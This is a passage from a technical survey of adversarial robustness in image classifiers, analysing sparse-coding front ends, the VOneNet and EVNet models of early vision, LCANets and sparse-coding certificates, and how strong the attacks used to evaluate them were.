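The polarizing front end did not extend to photographs. Bakiskan (2022), in *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, explains that patches of CIFAR-10 images vary so much that most filter outputs stay close enough to a threshold for an attacker to push them across it. The Santa Barbara group's next front end keeps the quantizer but puts a sparse code before it. It compares each small image patch with 500 learned patterns, keeps only the strongest matches, and records only whether each is positive or negative. The group hoped that keeping only the strongest matches would leave an attacker few coefficients to manipulate, and that recording only their signs would stop those coefficients from carrying a perturbation to the classifier.

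*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan and colleagues, November 2020) presented a randomized version. A few months later, *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) removed the randomness and tested the result with many more restarts.

### Learning a dictionary of patches

An orthonormal basis for N numbers has exactly N patterns. A dictionary, whose patterns are called atoms, is overcomplete if it has more than N. Extra atoms make shorter descriptions possible. In the plane, the point (1, 1) needs both patterns of the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a dictionary that also contains the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) describes it with one. However, the atoms overlap, and the same point has many descriptions.

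A 4-by-4 colour patch consists of 48 numbers. Bakiskan and colleagues learn 500 atoms for such patches, each of l2 length 1, from clean CIFAR-10 training images. They choose the atoms and the coefficients together to minimize

Σ ( ½‖p − Dα‖₂² + λ‖α‖₁ ),

where the sum runs over all patches p, D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, and α is the list of 500 coefficients for a patch. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second favours descriptions with few non-zero coefficients. No efficient method is certain to find the best atoms and coefficients together, but either set is easy to improve while the other stays fixed, so the algorithm alternates between them. It uses neither class labels nor attacked images, and takes about twelve minutes on a computer with 40 processor cores.

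The front end uses the atoms more simply than the learning algorithm does. It computes the inner product of each new patch with every atom, which is an ordinary convolution with 500 filters. These inner products are not a sparse code, because an atom similar to a good match also has a large inner product with the patch, even if it adds nothing to the description. In the example of the plane, the point (1, 1) has inner products of 1, 1 and 1.41 with the three atoms, although the diagonal atom alone describes it.

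Patches start at every second pixel, so they overlap. A 32-by-32 image gives 225 patches, in 15 rows of 15, and 112,500 inner products.

### Selection, threshold and sign

The front end turns the 500 inner products of each patch into a code in three steps:

1. It keeps the T inner products with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero.
2. It sets a kept coefficient to zero if its magnitude is below βε‖d‖₁, where d is the atom, ε is the attack budget and β is 3.
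3. It replaces each remaining coefficient by its sign, multiplied by ‖d‖₁.

The multiplication in the last step is optional, because later layers can learn their own scale. A decoder with three convolutional layers then turns the grid of codes back into a 32-by-32 colour image, and a standard residual network, ResNet-32, classifies it. The decoder and the classifier train together on clean images with the ordinary classification loss, so the decoder's output need not resemble the original image.

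The threshold determines which coefficients an attacker can change. A perturbation within the budget moves an inner product by at most ε‖d‖₁. Taking that amount as the unit, the threshold lies at 3, and the possibilities are:

| Clean magnitude | Clean code | Effect of the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | Stays 0 |
| From 2 to just under 3 | 0 | Can become 1 or −1 |
| From 3 to just under 4 | 1 or −1 | Can become 0 |
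| 4 or more | 1 or −1 | Stays above the threshold |

No perturbation within the budget can turn a 1 into a −1, because the inner product would have to move at least six units, from at least 3 to at most −3, and the attacker can move it by at most one. Bakiskan and colleagues require β to be greater than 1, but any β above ½ would be enough for this guarantee. The larger value also blanks out faint patches, where an attacker could otherwise create a code from almost no signal.

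After division by ‖d‖₁, as in the polarizing front end, the threshold at the usual budget of ε = 8/255 is 3ε, or 0.094. Suppose an atom detects an edge, with positive weights on one side and negative weights of equal total size on the other. Its normalized output is half the difference in brightness between the two sides. The front end therefore registers a perfectly aligned edge if the difference is at least 0.19, and an attacker can create or erase the entry if the difference is between about 0.13 and 0.25. Photographs contain many edges of this strength, and contrast varies continuously, so the gap that the polarization proposition requires is missing here too.

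The table also covers only the second step. An attacker can remove a coefficient far above 4 by pushing it out of the top T. If two positive inner products are aᵢ and aⱼ, with aᵢ the larger, some permitted perturbation reverses their order whenever

aᵢ − aⱼ < ε‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖₁.

When the reversal happens at the cutoff for the top T, one atom's entry drops from full size to zero and another's rises from zero to full size. Quantization limits how far any entry can move, but a small perturbation can still cause the largest change possible within that limit, as it can for a grey pixel near the threshold of a black-and-white quantizer.

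### Dropout at test time

The randomized version adds dropout between selection and threshold. It keeps the top 50 coefficients of each patch, then drops each of them with probability 0.95, so on average 2.5 of the 500 reach the threshold. Dropout is normally used only during training, but here it stays on when the network is in use. The system processes each image ten times with different random choices and averages the class probabilities, which raises clean accuracy by up to five percentage points over a single run.

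Bakiskan and colleagues give two reasons for dropping coefficients at random. If an attacker pushes a coefficient out of the top 50, the front end would probably have dropped it anyway, and the decoder and classifier have learned to work with missing coefficients. A false coefficient that the attacker pushes into the top 50 has only a one in twenty chance of surviving. With ten false coefficients in a patch, the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

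This argument is incomplete because dropout removes true entries at the same rate as false ones. If ten of the 50 selected coefficients are false, then on average a fifth of those that survive dropout are also false. False entries can also appear in any of the ten runs being averaged, so the probability that none ever appears is only 0.6%. Dropout may still help by training the later layers not to rely on any single entry, but it does not reduce the expected share of false entries in the code.

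### An attack through a second decoder

Bakiskan and colleagues first attacked the randomized version on CIFAR-10 with PGD through the whole system. They averaged each gradient over 40 random draws and replaced the quantizer with a smooth function on the backward pass. Accuracy fell from 80.06% to 61.28%, compared with about 42% for an adversarially trained ResNet-32 under the strongest attack against it.

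Another of their results suggested that something was wrong with this attack, which used all the weights of the defended network. When they instead computed perturbations on a separate, adversarially trained classifier and ignored the front end, accuracy fell further, to 57.76%, even though this required no access to the defended network.

They then devised a stronger attack using a second network with the same encoder. They trained a new decoder to reconstruct the original image from the code, using squared error and no class labels, and trained a new classifier on the reconstructions. Because the encoder and new decoder together return roughly the image they receive, the attacker can treat their combined slope as 1 when running PGD on the second network. Applying the resulting perturbations to the real defence lowered its accuracy to 39.53%.

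Treating the slope as 1 does not work directly on the real defence, where it leaves accuracy at 79.48%, because the real decoder's output need not resemble the image. On the second network, whose decoder does reproduce the image, it cut accuracy to 30.01%, whereas differentiating through the encoder and decoder left accuracy at 65.83%. The more exact gradient therefore gave the weaker attack, which suggests that the encoder is the main source of the masking.

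Bakiskan and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these numbers. An attack succeeds only if it changes which coefficients survive, and a decoder that reproduces the image may make it easier for the attacker to see how to do that. They found that the share of patches with at least one false entry in their code was higher under the transfer attack than under the white-box attack.

The table compares the defence with networks of the same architecture at 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training whose loss balances clean and robust accuracy.

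| CIFAR-10 defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.10% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.41% | 42.05% |
| Adversarial training with one-step attacks | 80.86% | 42.42% |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 45.79% |
| Sparse code with dropout | 80.06% | 39.53% |

A front end trained only on clean images comes within three points of standard adversarial training, which no earlier front end from the group had managed on photographs. However, it was attacked less thoroughly, with 20 steps from one starting point, compared with 100 steps from each of 50 starting points for the adversarially trained networks. Bakiskan and colleagues point out that the total computation was similar, because each step against the front end needs 40 gradients and each gradient takes 5.4 times as much computation. But similar computation does not necessarily make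 the attacks equally strong.

They also ran the transfer attack with more computation. Accuracy was 38.93% with 100 steps, 39.25% with 100 random draws per step, and 39.38% with ten restarts. These small changes show that the attack had nearly converged on the second network, but not that it had found the worst perturbations for the real one, whose decoder and classifier have different weights. The paper doesn't report similar tests for the white-box attack, where they would have been more informative.

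### Which steps provide the robustness

Bakiskan and colleagues removed one step at a time, retrained the decoder and classifier, and attacked each variant again:

| Randomized version | Clean | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without threshold and signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without dropout | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without top-T selection | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

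They conclude that every component improves robustness. The worst-case accuracy, which is the lowest figure in each row, supports this, but the components contribute very unequally. Quantization, which adds the threshold and signs, raises accuracy under the white-box attack by 23 points but worst-case accuracy by less than two, so nearly all of its apparent benefit is gradient masking. Selection contributes the most, since worst-case accuracy is 16 points lower without it.

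The variant without dropout has 76.61% accuracy under the white-box attack, almost the same as without any attack, but transferred perturbations reduce it to 34.68%. Dropout makes the white-box attack stronger because averaging over random choices smooths a loss that is otherwise made of flat steps. In earlier randomized front ends, by contrast, randomness obstructed the attacker.

With T = 1 and no dropout, each patch keeps only its single best match. Clean accuracy was then 81.48% and accuracy under the transfer attack was 39.42%, practically the same as for the complete version. Two intermediate settings, T = 5 with half the coefficients dropped and T = 10 with three quarters dropped, gave 38.63% and 36.40% under the attack. Robustness seems to depend on how few coefficients survive, whether or not dropout is used to reduce their number.

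Bakiskan and colleagues also tested whether blur, sparsity or randomness could explain the robustness, and found that none of them gave protection on its own. Images that pass through the encoder and the image-reproducing decoder come out blurred, so they put a Gaussian blur of matching strength in front of a classifier. White-box PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Accuracy fell to 0.06% for a sparse autoencoder that keeps 50 of 500 channels but learns its filters by ordinary classification training, and to 0.08% for a classifier with heavy test-time dropout in a widened first layer.

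### Larger images

To test whether the method works on larger images, Bakiskan and colleagues used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with images of 160 by 160 pixels. They learned 1,000 atoms for patches of 8 by 8 pixels and used EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, as the classifier. The strongest attack on the front end was again the one transferred from a second decoder.

| Attack budget on Imagenette | No defence | Adversarial training with PGD | TRADES | Sparse code with dropout |
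|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.35% | 80.97% | 80.08% | 79.36% |
| 2/255 | 11.44% | 75.31% | 75.67% | 76.03% |
| 4/255 | 0.28% | 68.81% | 70.75% | 72.81% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 53.32% | 59.46% | 65.45% |

The front end has the highest accuracy at every budget, and its lead grows with the budget. In his dissertation, Bakiskan suggests that patches vary less in larger images because each patch covers a smaller part of the image. The dictionary would then fit the patches better, and the quantizer would lose less information. An 8-by-8 patch covers 0.25% of an Imagenette image, compared with 1.6% for a 4-by-4 patch in CIFAR-10.

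Less favourable explanations are also possible. Imagenette has only 9,469 training images, and the 2020 paper says this may have held adversarial training back. The attack on the front end may also have been less effective here. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy by 7 points with the front end and by 15 for the PGD-trained network. The slower decline could mean that the front end attenuates perturbations well, but it is also typical of a badly aimed attack, and a transfer attack depends on how closely the network used to compute it resembles the one it targets. The adversarially trained networks were attacked directly, so the comparison probably favours the front end.

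### The version without dropout

The 2021 version keeps 15 coefficients per patch and drops the random step. Dropping it makes the defence easier to test, because the attacker no longer has to average gradients over random draws and can use that computation for restarts. Bakiskan and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD from each of 100 starting points. They also let the gradient flow through the top 30 coefficients instead of only the 15 selected, which serves much the same purpose as the refined projection in the attack on the sparsifying front end.

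| CIFAR-10 defence | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.6 | l1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.41% | 43.27% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 45.79% | 51.35% | 21.15% |
| Sparse code, T = 15 | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

Compared with PGD-based adversarial training, the front end is 6 points more accurate on clean images and 6 points less accurate under l-infinity attack. It is 8 points more accurate under l2 attack and 27 points more accurate under l1 attack. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that every attack, whatever its norm, has to turn zeros in the code into ones or ones into zeros, whereas an adversarially trained network has learned to resist one kind of perturbation. The division into patches probably also helps, because an l1 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels, and each pixel lies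 in at most four of the 225 patches.

The comparison under l2 and l1 is weaker evidence for the defence than it appears, because the adversarially trained networks were trained only on l-infinity perturbations. Networks trained on l2 or l1 attacks would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include them. The l1 attack may also be weak, because each PGD step in Bakiskan and colleagues' formula changes every pixel in proportion to its gradient, whereas the most efficient step under an l1 budget changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.

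### From 10 restarts to 100

Bakiskan and colleagues also report how the l-infinity figures depend on the attack's settings. The baseline attack takes 40 steps from each of ten starting points and passes the gradient only through the selected coefficients.

| Coefficients kept | Clean | 1 start, 1,000 steps | 10 starts | 100 starts | 100 starts, wider gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.81% | 59.91% | 44.79% | 34.89% | 37.83% |
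| 2 | 83.03% | 61.35% | 47.89% | 37.48% | 37.92% |
| 5 | 83.24% | 60.37% | 47.11% | 36.66% | 32.83% |
| 10 | 84.71% | 60.06% | 48.48% | 39.69% | 36.16% |
| 15 | 85.45% | 57.13% | 46.89% | 38.43% | 37.33% |
| 20 | 85.46% | 51.39% | 40.96% | 32.63% | 37.25% |

With 15 coefficients, increasing the number of starting points from 10 to 100 reduced accuracy from 46.89% to 38.43%. A single start with 1,000 steps left accuracy at 57.13%, so one long run is less effective than many short ones. One would expect this of a code that changes in jumps, because the attacker sees only the jumps near each starting point, and a new start gives access to others.

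By contrast, the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained network had settled. The PGD-trained ResNet-32 had 42.05% accuracy under 100 steps from 50 starting points in the 2020 paper, and 42.03% under 40 steps from 100 starting points in the 2021 paper, with the same loss function in both. For the front end, each tenfold increase in the number of starts removed another eight to ten percentage points, with little sign of levelling off, so 37.33% is clearly not a converged figure. If the trend continued, 1,000 starts would leave about 30%, though this is a rough extrapolation because the single-start attack also used more and smaller steps.

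The choice of gradient also affects accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. At 100 starts, the wider gradient lowered accuracy by nearly four points with five coefficients and raised it by almost five points with 20 coefficients. The two attacks must therefore succeed on partly different images. The evaluation checklist advises counting an image as an error when either attack succeeds, which would probably give a lower accuracy than either column.

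Bakiskan and colleagues chose T = 15 for the comparison with adversarial training because it gives high accuracy both on clean images and under attack. When attacks have not converged, choosing the best of six networks also tends to favour one on which the attack happened to be weak.

Both papers tested the T = 1 encoder without dropout, and the results also bear on the randomized version. In 2020, the encoder's accuracy was 65.82% under the white-box attack with one start and 39.42% under the transfer attack. In 2021, it was 34.89% under the white-box attack with 100 starts. The networks were trained separately, but their clean accuracies differ by only a third of a point. More restarts thus roughly halved accuracy under the white-box attack, bringing it below the transfer figure. The complete randomized version's 39.53% would probably also fall with a comparable number of restarts, though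 such an attack would take a lot of computation because each step requires 40 random draws. The 2021 paper gives no result for the second-decoder attack on the version without dropout.

### A black-box attack that changes one value at a time

Bakiskan and colleagues also tried attacks that use no gradients from the network. Zeroth order optimization (ZOO) estimates the gradient by slightly changing pixel values one at a time and measuring the change in the network's output. They tested it on 100 images that each network had classified correctly. It succeeded on all of them against the undefended and adversarially trained networks, and on 7% against the sparse code.

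The quantizer is the reason. For an atom with 48 entries of equal size, changing one pixel value by 0.01 moves the inner product by 0.0014, while the threshold is at 0.65. The code stays the same unless a coefficient is almost exactly at the threshold or at the edge of the top 15. When the code stays the same, so does the output, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The seven successful perturbations had an average l2 length of 0.04, so these images must already have been close to an error.

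The 7% figure therefore shows that the front end is flat under tiny changes to single values, not that harmful perturbations are rare. PGD made the same network misclassify 29% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly with an l2 budget of 0.6, and 56% with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Bakiskan and colleagues conclude only that this type of attack is not applicable to their defence, and acknowledge that the result does not prove it secure.

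Two other black-box attacks use only the predicted class. They start from an image of another class and move towards the original for as long as the error persists. The Boundary Attack needed perturbations of average length 3.04 against the front end and about 0.9 against the adversarially trained networks. HopSkipJump, a more recent attack, needed 3.43 and about 2. These lengths are also hard to interpret as measures of robustness, because white-box PGD finds many errors within 0.6. A search that relies on a smooth decision boundary probably works poorly when the boundary is made of many small jumps.

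Square, the random search in AutoAttack, would be a more informative black-box test. It changes whole blocks of pixels by the full budget, enough to move many coefficients across their thresholds at once, and it does not need a smooth boundary. AutoAttack's gradient attacks would be less useful unless the evaluator first replaced the quantizer's slope, because every gradient would otherwise be zero. A limited search found no AutoAttack results for either version, and no adaptive attack on them by another team. Bakiskan's dissertation restates both defences and illustrates AutoAttack and Square in its background chapter, but its chapter on front ends reports no results from these attacks. The group has published its code, so anyone can run these tests.

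### What a certificate can cover

An entry of the sparse code stays zero under attack if its inner product is below two units, and stays non-zero if its inner product is at least four units and the attack cannot push it out of the top T. An image is provably safe if every entry in every patch meets one of these conditions, because the decoder then receives the same input with and without the attack. Few photographs are likely to qualify. The combination-counting method that Chen and colleagues applied to pixels would not help much. If only one in a thousand of the 112,500 inner products can switch, there are about 2¹¹² combinations to check, and their method stopped at around 2³⁰.

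A different approach measures how stable the whole code is. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, derive a certificate for a linear classifier that acts on a true sparse code, which the encoder finds by minimizing

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

over all codes z for a fixed dictionary D. This is the lasso, a standard method in statistics. Let r be the part of the image that the code fails to reconstruct. At the minimum, every atom in use satisfies |dᵢᵀr| = λ, and every other atom satisfies |dᵢᵀr| ≤ λ. The difference λ − |dᵢᵀr| therefore measures how far an unused atom is from entering the code.

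The encoder gap τ_s is the (s + 1)-th smallest of these differences. Apart from the s atoms that are in use or closest to being used, every atom is at least τ_s away from entering the code. If an image has a large gap, the atoms that could appear in its code are known in advance. The gap depends only on the clean image, so a designer can compute it without running any attack.

Now suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of l2 length at most ν. Sulam and colleagues prove that the reconstruction moves by at most ν. The quantity dᵢᵀr can then change by at most 2ν, once through the image and once through the reconstruction, so an atom with a gap of more than 2ν stays out. All changes to the code are confined to the s atoms set aside. On codes with so few atoms, the dictionary nearly preserves length. If it changes the squared length of any such code by at most a fraction η_s, the code itself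 moves by at most ν/√(1 − η_s). The predicted class therefore stays the same as long as

ν ≤ min{ τ_s/2, ρ√(1 − η_s)/c },

where ρ is the lead of the winning class's score over the next, and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. With a gap of 0.2, η_s = 0.5, a lead of 0.3 and c = 2, the two limits are 0.1 and 0.106, and the certified radius is 0.1.

Since no gap can exceed λ, the radius cannot exceed λ/2. A larger λ raises this limit but makes the code cruder, which reduces accuracy. The limit still allows a useful radius. The theory scales each image to length 1 or less, and if a photograph's colour values are around 0.5, changing them all by 8/255 perturbs the image by about 6% of its length. With λ = 0.2, the limit is 0.1, or 10% of the maximum length.

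Overlap between atoms is a bigger obstacle. Nobody can compute η_s efficiently for a given dictionary, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with upper bounds based on the overlaps. The simplest is (s − 1)μ, where μ is the largest inner product between two different atoms, and the certificate holds only if this is below 1. Any 500 atoms in 48 dimensions must include two with an inner product of at least 0.137, so this version fails once s exceeds 8. Learned atoms probably overlap far more. Sulam and colleagues use a somewhat tighter bound, which sums an atom's largest overlaps, but they warn that the conditions may still become prohibitive for convolutional dictionaries, whose atoms recur at overlapping positions, as they do in the Santa Barbara front end.

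Their experiments reflect this difficulty. On MNIST they certified 200 test images and found accuracies comparable to those of randomized smoothing, a method that certifies any classifier by averaging its predictions over Gaussian noise. Their certificate takes much less computation and does not depend on random sampling. But the dictionary was not overcomplete, with 256 atoms for 784 pixels, and a training penalty kept the atoms nearly orthogonal. On CIFAR-10 they showed that learned dictionaries have a positive gap but did not report certified accuracy.

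They also prove a bound on how much worse the loss under attack can be on new images than on the training set, provided the gap on every training image exceeds 2ν. Apart from logarithmic factors, the leading term is the largest possible loss times √((d + 1)p/m), for p atoms, d pixels and m training images. With the MNIST dictionary and 60,000 images, the square root is already 1.8, so the bound doesn't rule out any loss. It is still useful because it shows that robustness need not make learning much harder, since the attack budget affects only a smaller term that shrinks like 1/m.

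The certificate of Sulam and colleagues does not transfer to the code of Bakiskan and colleagues, even for a dictionary with little overlap. A lasso code varies continuously with the image, so a small perturbation changes it only slightly, and a linear classifier turns that into a small change in score. The code of Bakiskan and colleagues jumps by a full entry whenever a coefficient crosses its threshold or drops out of the top T, and a convolutional decoder and classifier can amplify the jump. Taking signs removes the perturbation from coefficients that stay on the same side, but it also removes the continuity that the certificate's proof requires.

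## Fixed filters modelled on early vision

The Santa Barbara group chose its filters to limit how much of a perturbation gets through. Other researchers have modelled theirs on the monkey visual system and then tested whether the result was robust. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) began by comparing 30 image classifiers with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process images. The better a network's activity predicted the neurons' responses, the more accurate the network was under weak white-box attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

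### VOneNet

To test whether imitating V1 makes a network robust, Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet. It replaces the first block of an ordinary CNN with a fixed model of V1, which processes an image in three steps:

1. It applies 512 Gabor filters, each a patch of light and dark bars that fades out towards the edges. The designers draw each filter's orientation, size, shape and bar width at random from distributions measured in monkeys.
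2. It applies one of two nonlinearities. Half the channels imitate V1's simple cells and use a ReLU. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine the squared outputs of two filters whose bars are a quarter of a cycle apart. A complex cell therefore responds to bars of the right width and orientation wherever they fall.
3. It scales the outputs to match the average spike count of a V1 neuron over 25 milliseconds, which is 0.324, and adds Gaussian noise to each output with a variance equal to the output itself.

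A trained layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network takes as input. The noise is strong, with a standard deviation of 0.57 for an output of 0.324, and it stays on during training and use. Training uses only ordinary ImageNet images, with no adversarial examples.

Dapello and colleagues attacked the whole network with PGD, using EOT to average the gradient over ten random draws at every step. The front end is differentiable, so the attacker does not need a substitute for its gradient. They used two budgets for each norm: 1/1020 and 1/255 for l-infinity, 0.15 and 0.6 for l2, and 40 and 160 for l1. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attacks for networks based on ResNet50, a standard 50-layer classifier.

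| ImageNet network | Clean accuracy | Average under six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% |

VOneNet nearly matches the adversarially trained network under attack and is 9 percentage points more accurate on clean images. But the attack budgets are small. The larger l-infinity budget is a quarter of the one used in adversarial training, and the smaller is a sixteenth.

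In the reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer doubted that the attack was strong enough, because ten draws might be too few for such a noisy signal and PGD's small steps could leave it stuck at a poor solution. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, later checked the number of draws on 500 images. Increasing it from 10 to 64 reduced accuracy at 1/255 only marginally, and using more than about 32 PGD steps made little difference. A large error from noisy gradients is therefore unlikely, though a gradient-free attack would be a useful further test.

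### Early Vision Networks

Before an image reaches V1, it passes through the retina and a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Piper and colleagues put a model of both in front of VOneNet's filters and call the result an Early Vision Network (EVNet). The model has three colour channels, which imitate the brain's parvocellular (P) cells, and one brightness channel, which imitates its magnocellular (M) cells. Each channel has four stages.

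The first stage, light adaptation, subtracts the image's mean brightness from every pixel and divides by that mean. Doubling the brightness of the whole image then changes nothing. The second stage applies a centre-surround filter, the difference between a narrow Gaussian and a wider one:

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − k · exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²),

where r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and the surround, and k is the relative strength of the surround. The third stage divides each output by a measure of local contrast:

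output = a / (c₅₀ + local contrast)ⁿ,

where a is the filter's output, the local contrast is the root mean square of nearby outputs, and c₅₀ and n are constants. The last stage adds noise. Piper and colleagues tuned the constants until the channels' responses to moving gratings matched six average properties of real neurons, such as the radius of the centre.

Neither division removes a perturbation, because each scales the image and the perturbation together. For example, in an image with a mean brightness of 0.25, light adaptation turns a pixel change of 1/255 into one of 4/255, but it also makes the differences between pixels four times larger.

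Piper and colleagues attacked EVNet the same way as VOneNet, using PGD with ten draws per step, and extended the tests to larger budgets. They also retrained VOneNet with slightly finer filters and a 50-millisecond spike count.

| Norm and budget | ResNet50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| l-infinity, 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
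| l-infinity, 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l2, 0.15 | 37.2% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| l2, 0.6 | 1.8% | 42.3% | 48.0% |
| l1, 40 | 33.6% | 64.5% | 64.0% |
| l1, 160 | 1.7% | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| l1, 640 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 6.0% |

EVNet improves on VOneNet mainly at the middle budgets. At 4/255, a common budget for ImageNet, both have close to zero accuracy, whereas Qin and colleagues measured 39.7% for an adversarially trained network with a different architecture. The fall to zero as the budget grows at least suggests that the attack works, unlike the slow declines seen with some of the quantizing front ends.

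Over all twelve attacks, including two larger l2 budgets and an l1 budget of 2,560, accuracy averaged 26.1% for VOneNet, 28.3% for EVNet and 31.3% for an adversarially trained ResNet50. The ResNet50 appears to be the one Dapello and colleagues tested. If so, its average over the six stronger attacks is about 10%, compared with 1.6% for VOneNet and 2.7% for EVNet.

### Noise, filters and nonlinearity

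Dapello and colleagues changed one part of VOneNet at a time and retrained the network. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the six attacks averaged. "Corrupted" refers to images with ordinary damage such as blur or snow.

| Change to VOneNet | Under attack | Corrupted | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn uniformly, not from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
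| No fine-grained filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No coarse filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, VOneNet's accuracy under attack is 20.5%, only 4 percentage points above an ordinary ResNet50's. The Gabor filters and nonlinearities therefore contribute little on their own.

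This also limits how much of the robustness frequency filtering can explain. The narrowest bars in VOneNet's filters repeat about every five pixels, so the front end largely ignores finer patterns, where an attacker might hide a perturbation. If ignoring those patterns were the main protection, removing more of the fine filters should make the network more robust. When they were removed, accuracy under attack fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy, and the ratio of the two went from 71.3% to 70.6%.

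Noise alone is not enough either. Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 and obtained less than half of VOneNet's improvement, averaged over attacks and corruptions. One possible reason is that a trainable first layer, unlike fixed filters, can learn to carry fragile features strongly enough to survive the noise.

EVNet gives similar evidence. These are its results under the same six attacks:

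| Network | Clean accuracy | Average under six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| VOneNet, retrained | 72.9% | 50.5% |
| EVNet | 70.5% | 53.8% |
| EVNet without P cells | 60.7% | 46.7% |
| EVNet without M cells | 70.3% | 54.0% |
| EVNet without light adaptation | 69.8% | 55.1% |
| EVNet without contrast normalization | 70.7% | 53.5% |
| EVNet without noise before the V1 stage | 72.6% | 48.5% |
| EVNet without the V1 stage | 71.6% | 51.8% |

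When Piper and colleagues removed EVNet's early noise and increased the V1 noise to compensate, its accuracy under attack fell below VOneNet's. EVNet's advantage therefore seems to come from adding some of the noise earlier, not from the extra filtering. Noisy centre-surround filters without the V1 stage do slightly better than VOneNet, so the V1 stage is not essential.

Noise protects VOneNet mainly through its effect on training, rather than by disrupting the attack. Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise and then switched the noise off during both the attack and classification. More than half of the gain in robustness remained, so training with noise must have changed the later layers.

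A linear score shows how this could happen and why the protection is limited. Suppose the later layers compute vᵀa from the front-end outputs a, and each output has independent noise of standard deviation s. The noise typically shifts the score by s‖v‖₂, so training favours weights that keep this shift small compared with the score's distance from the class boundary. If that distance is five times the typical shift, an attacker must change the outputs by at least 5s in l2 norm to cause an error.

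The noise has a length of about s√n. VOneNet has 512 channels on a 56-by-56 grid, or about 1.6 million outputs, so √n is about 1,270. A network can therefore learn to ignore random changes hundreds of times longer than the adversarial change that makes it misclassify an image. This fits VOneNet's gains at small budgets and its collapse at 4/255. It also fits the failure of the maxout networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noisy pixels and attacked at a budget of 0.25, about 64 times VOneNet's 1/255.

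On this account, noise helps by making the response less steep rather than less linear. This supports the version of the excessive-linearity hypothesis in which large gradients cause adversarial vulnerability. The explanation remains tentative because neither paper reports the size of these networks' gradients.

The results do not show that networks are robust because they resemble V1. Drawing the filter settings from a uniform distribution did not change accuracy under attack, and Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that VOneNet predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also disputes the biological explanation and, as its title suggests, argues for wavelets over a model of the monkey brain.

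### Sparse codes from competing neurons

VOneNet does not model the competition between neurons observed in V1. *LCANets* (2022) describes CNNs whose front end uses such competition to compute a sparse code. These networks test the effect of nonlinearity better than VOneNet does, because the competition is strongly nonlinear but involves no noise.

Each neuron m has a pattern φₘ of length 1, an internal state uₘ and an output aₘ. In a common version of the method, the state changes at a rate proportional to

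φₘᵀx − uₘ − Σ (φₘᵀφₖ)aₖ, summed over all k ≠ m,

and the output is uₘ − c if uₘ exceeds a threshold c, and zero otherwise. A neuron charges up when its pattern matches the image x, and active neurons with overlapping patterns inhibit it.

For the point (1, 1) used earlier and the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the inner products are 1, 1 and 1.41, all above a threshold of 0.2. The diagonal neuron settles at an output of 1.21 and inhibits each of the others by 0.86. Their states fall to 0.14, below the threshold, so only the diagonal neuron stays active. The patch encoder of Bakiskan and colleagues would instead rank the three inner products without using any of them to reduce the others.

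Most earlier tests of whether sparse codes resist attacks, as their designers had hoped, assumed an attacker who knew little or nothing about the sparse layer. In slides on *LCANets*, Teti reports that the networks were competitive under a black-box attack on a video dataset, but not robust when a PGD attacker had full knowledge of the front end. The paper itself concludes that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks". Because the competition between neurons is deterministic, the attacker does not need to average over noise.

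This isn't surprising, because the code is linear in the image as long as the same neurons stay active, and its slope can be steep. If two active patterns have an inner product of 0.9, a perturbation of length 1 can change the code by up to 1/√(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.2. Competition determines which neurons are active but does not by itself limit this slope.

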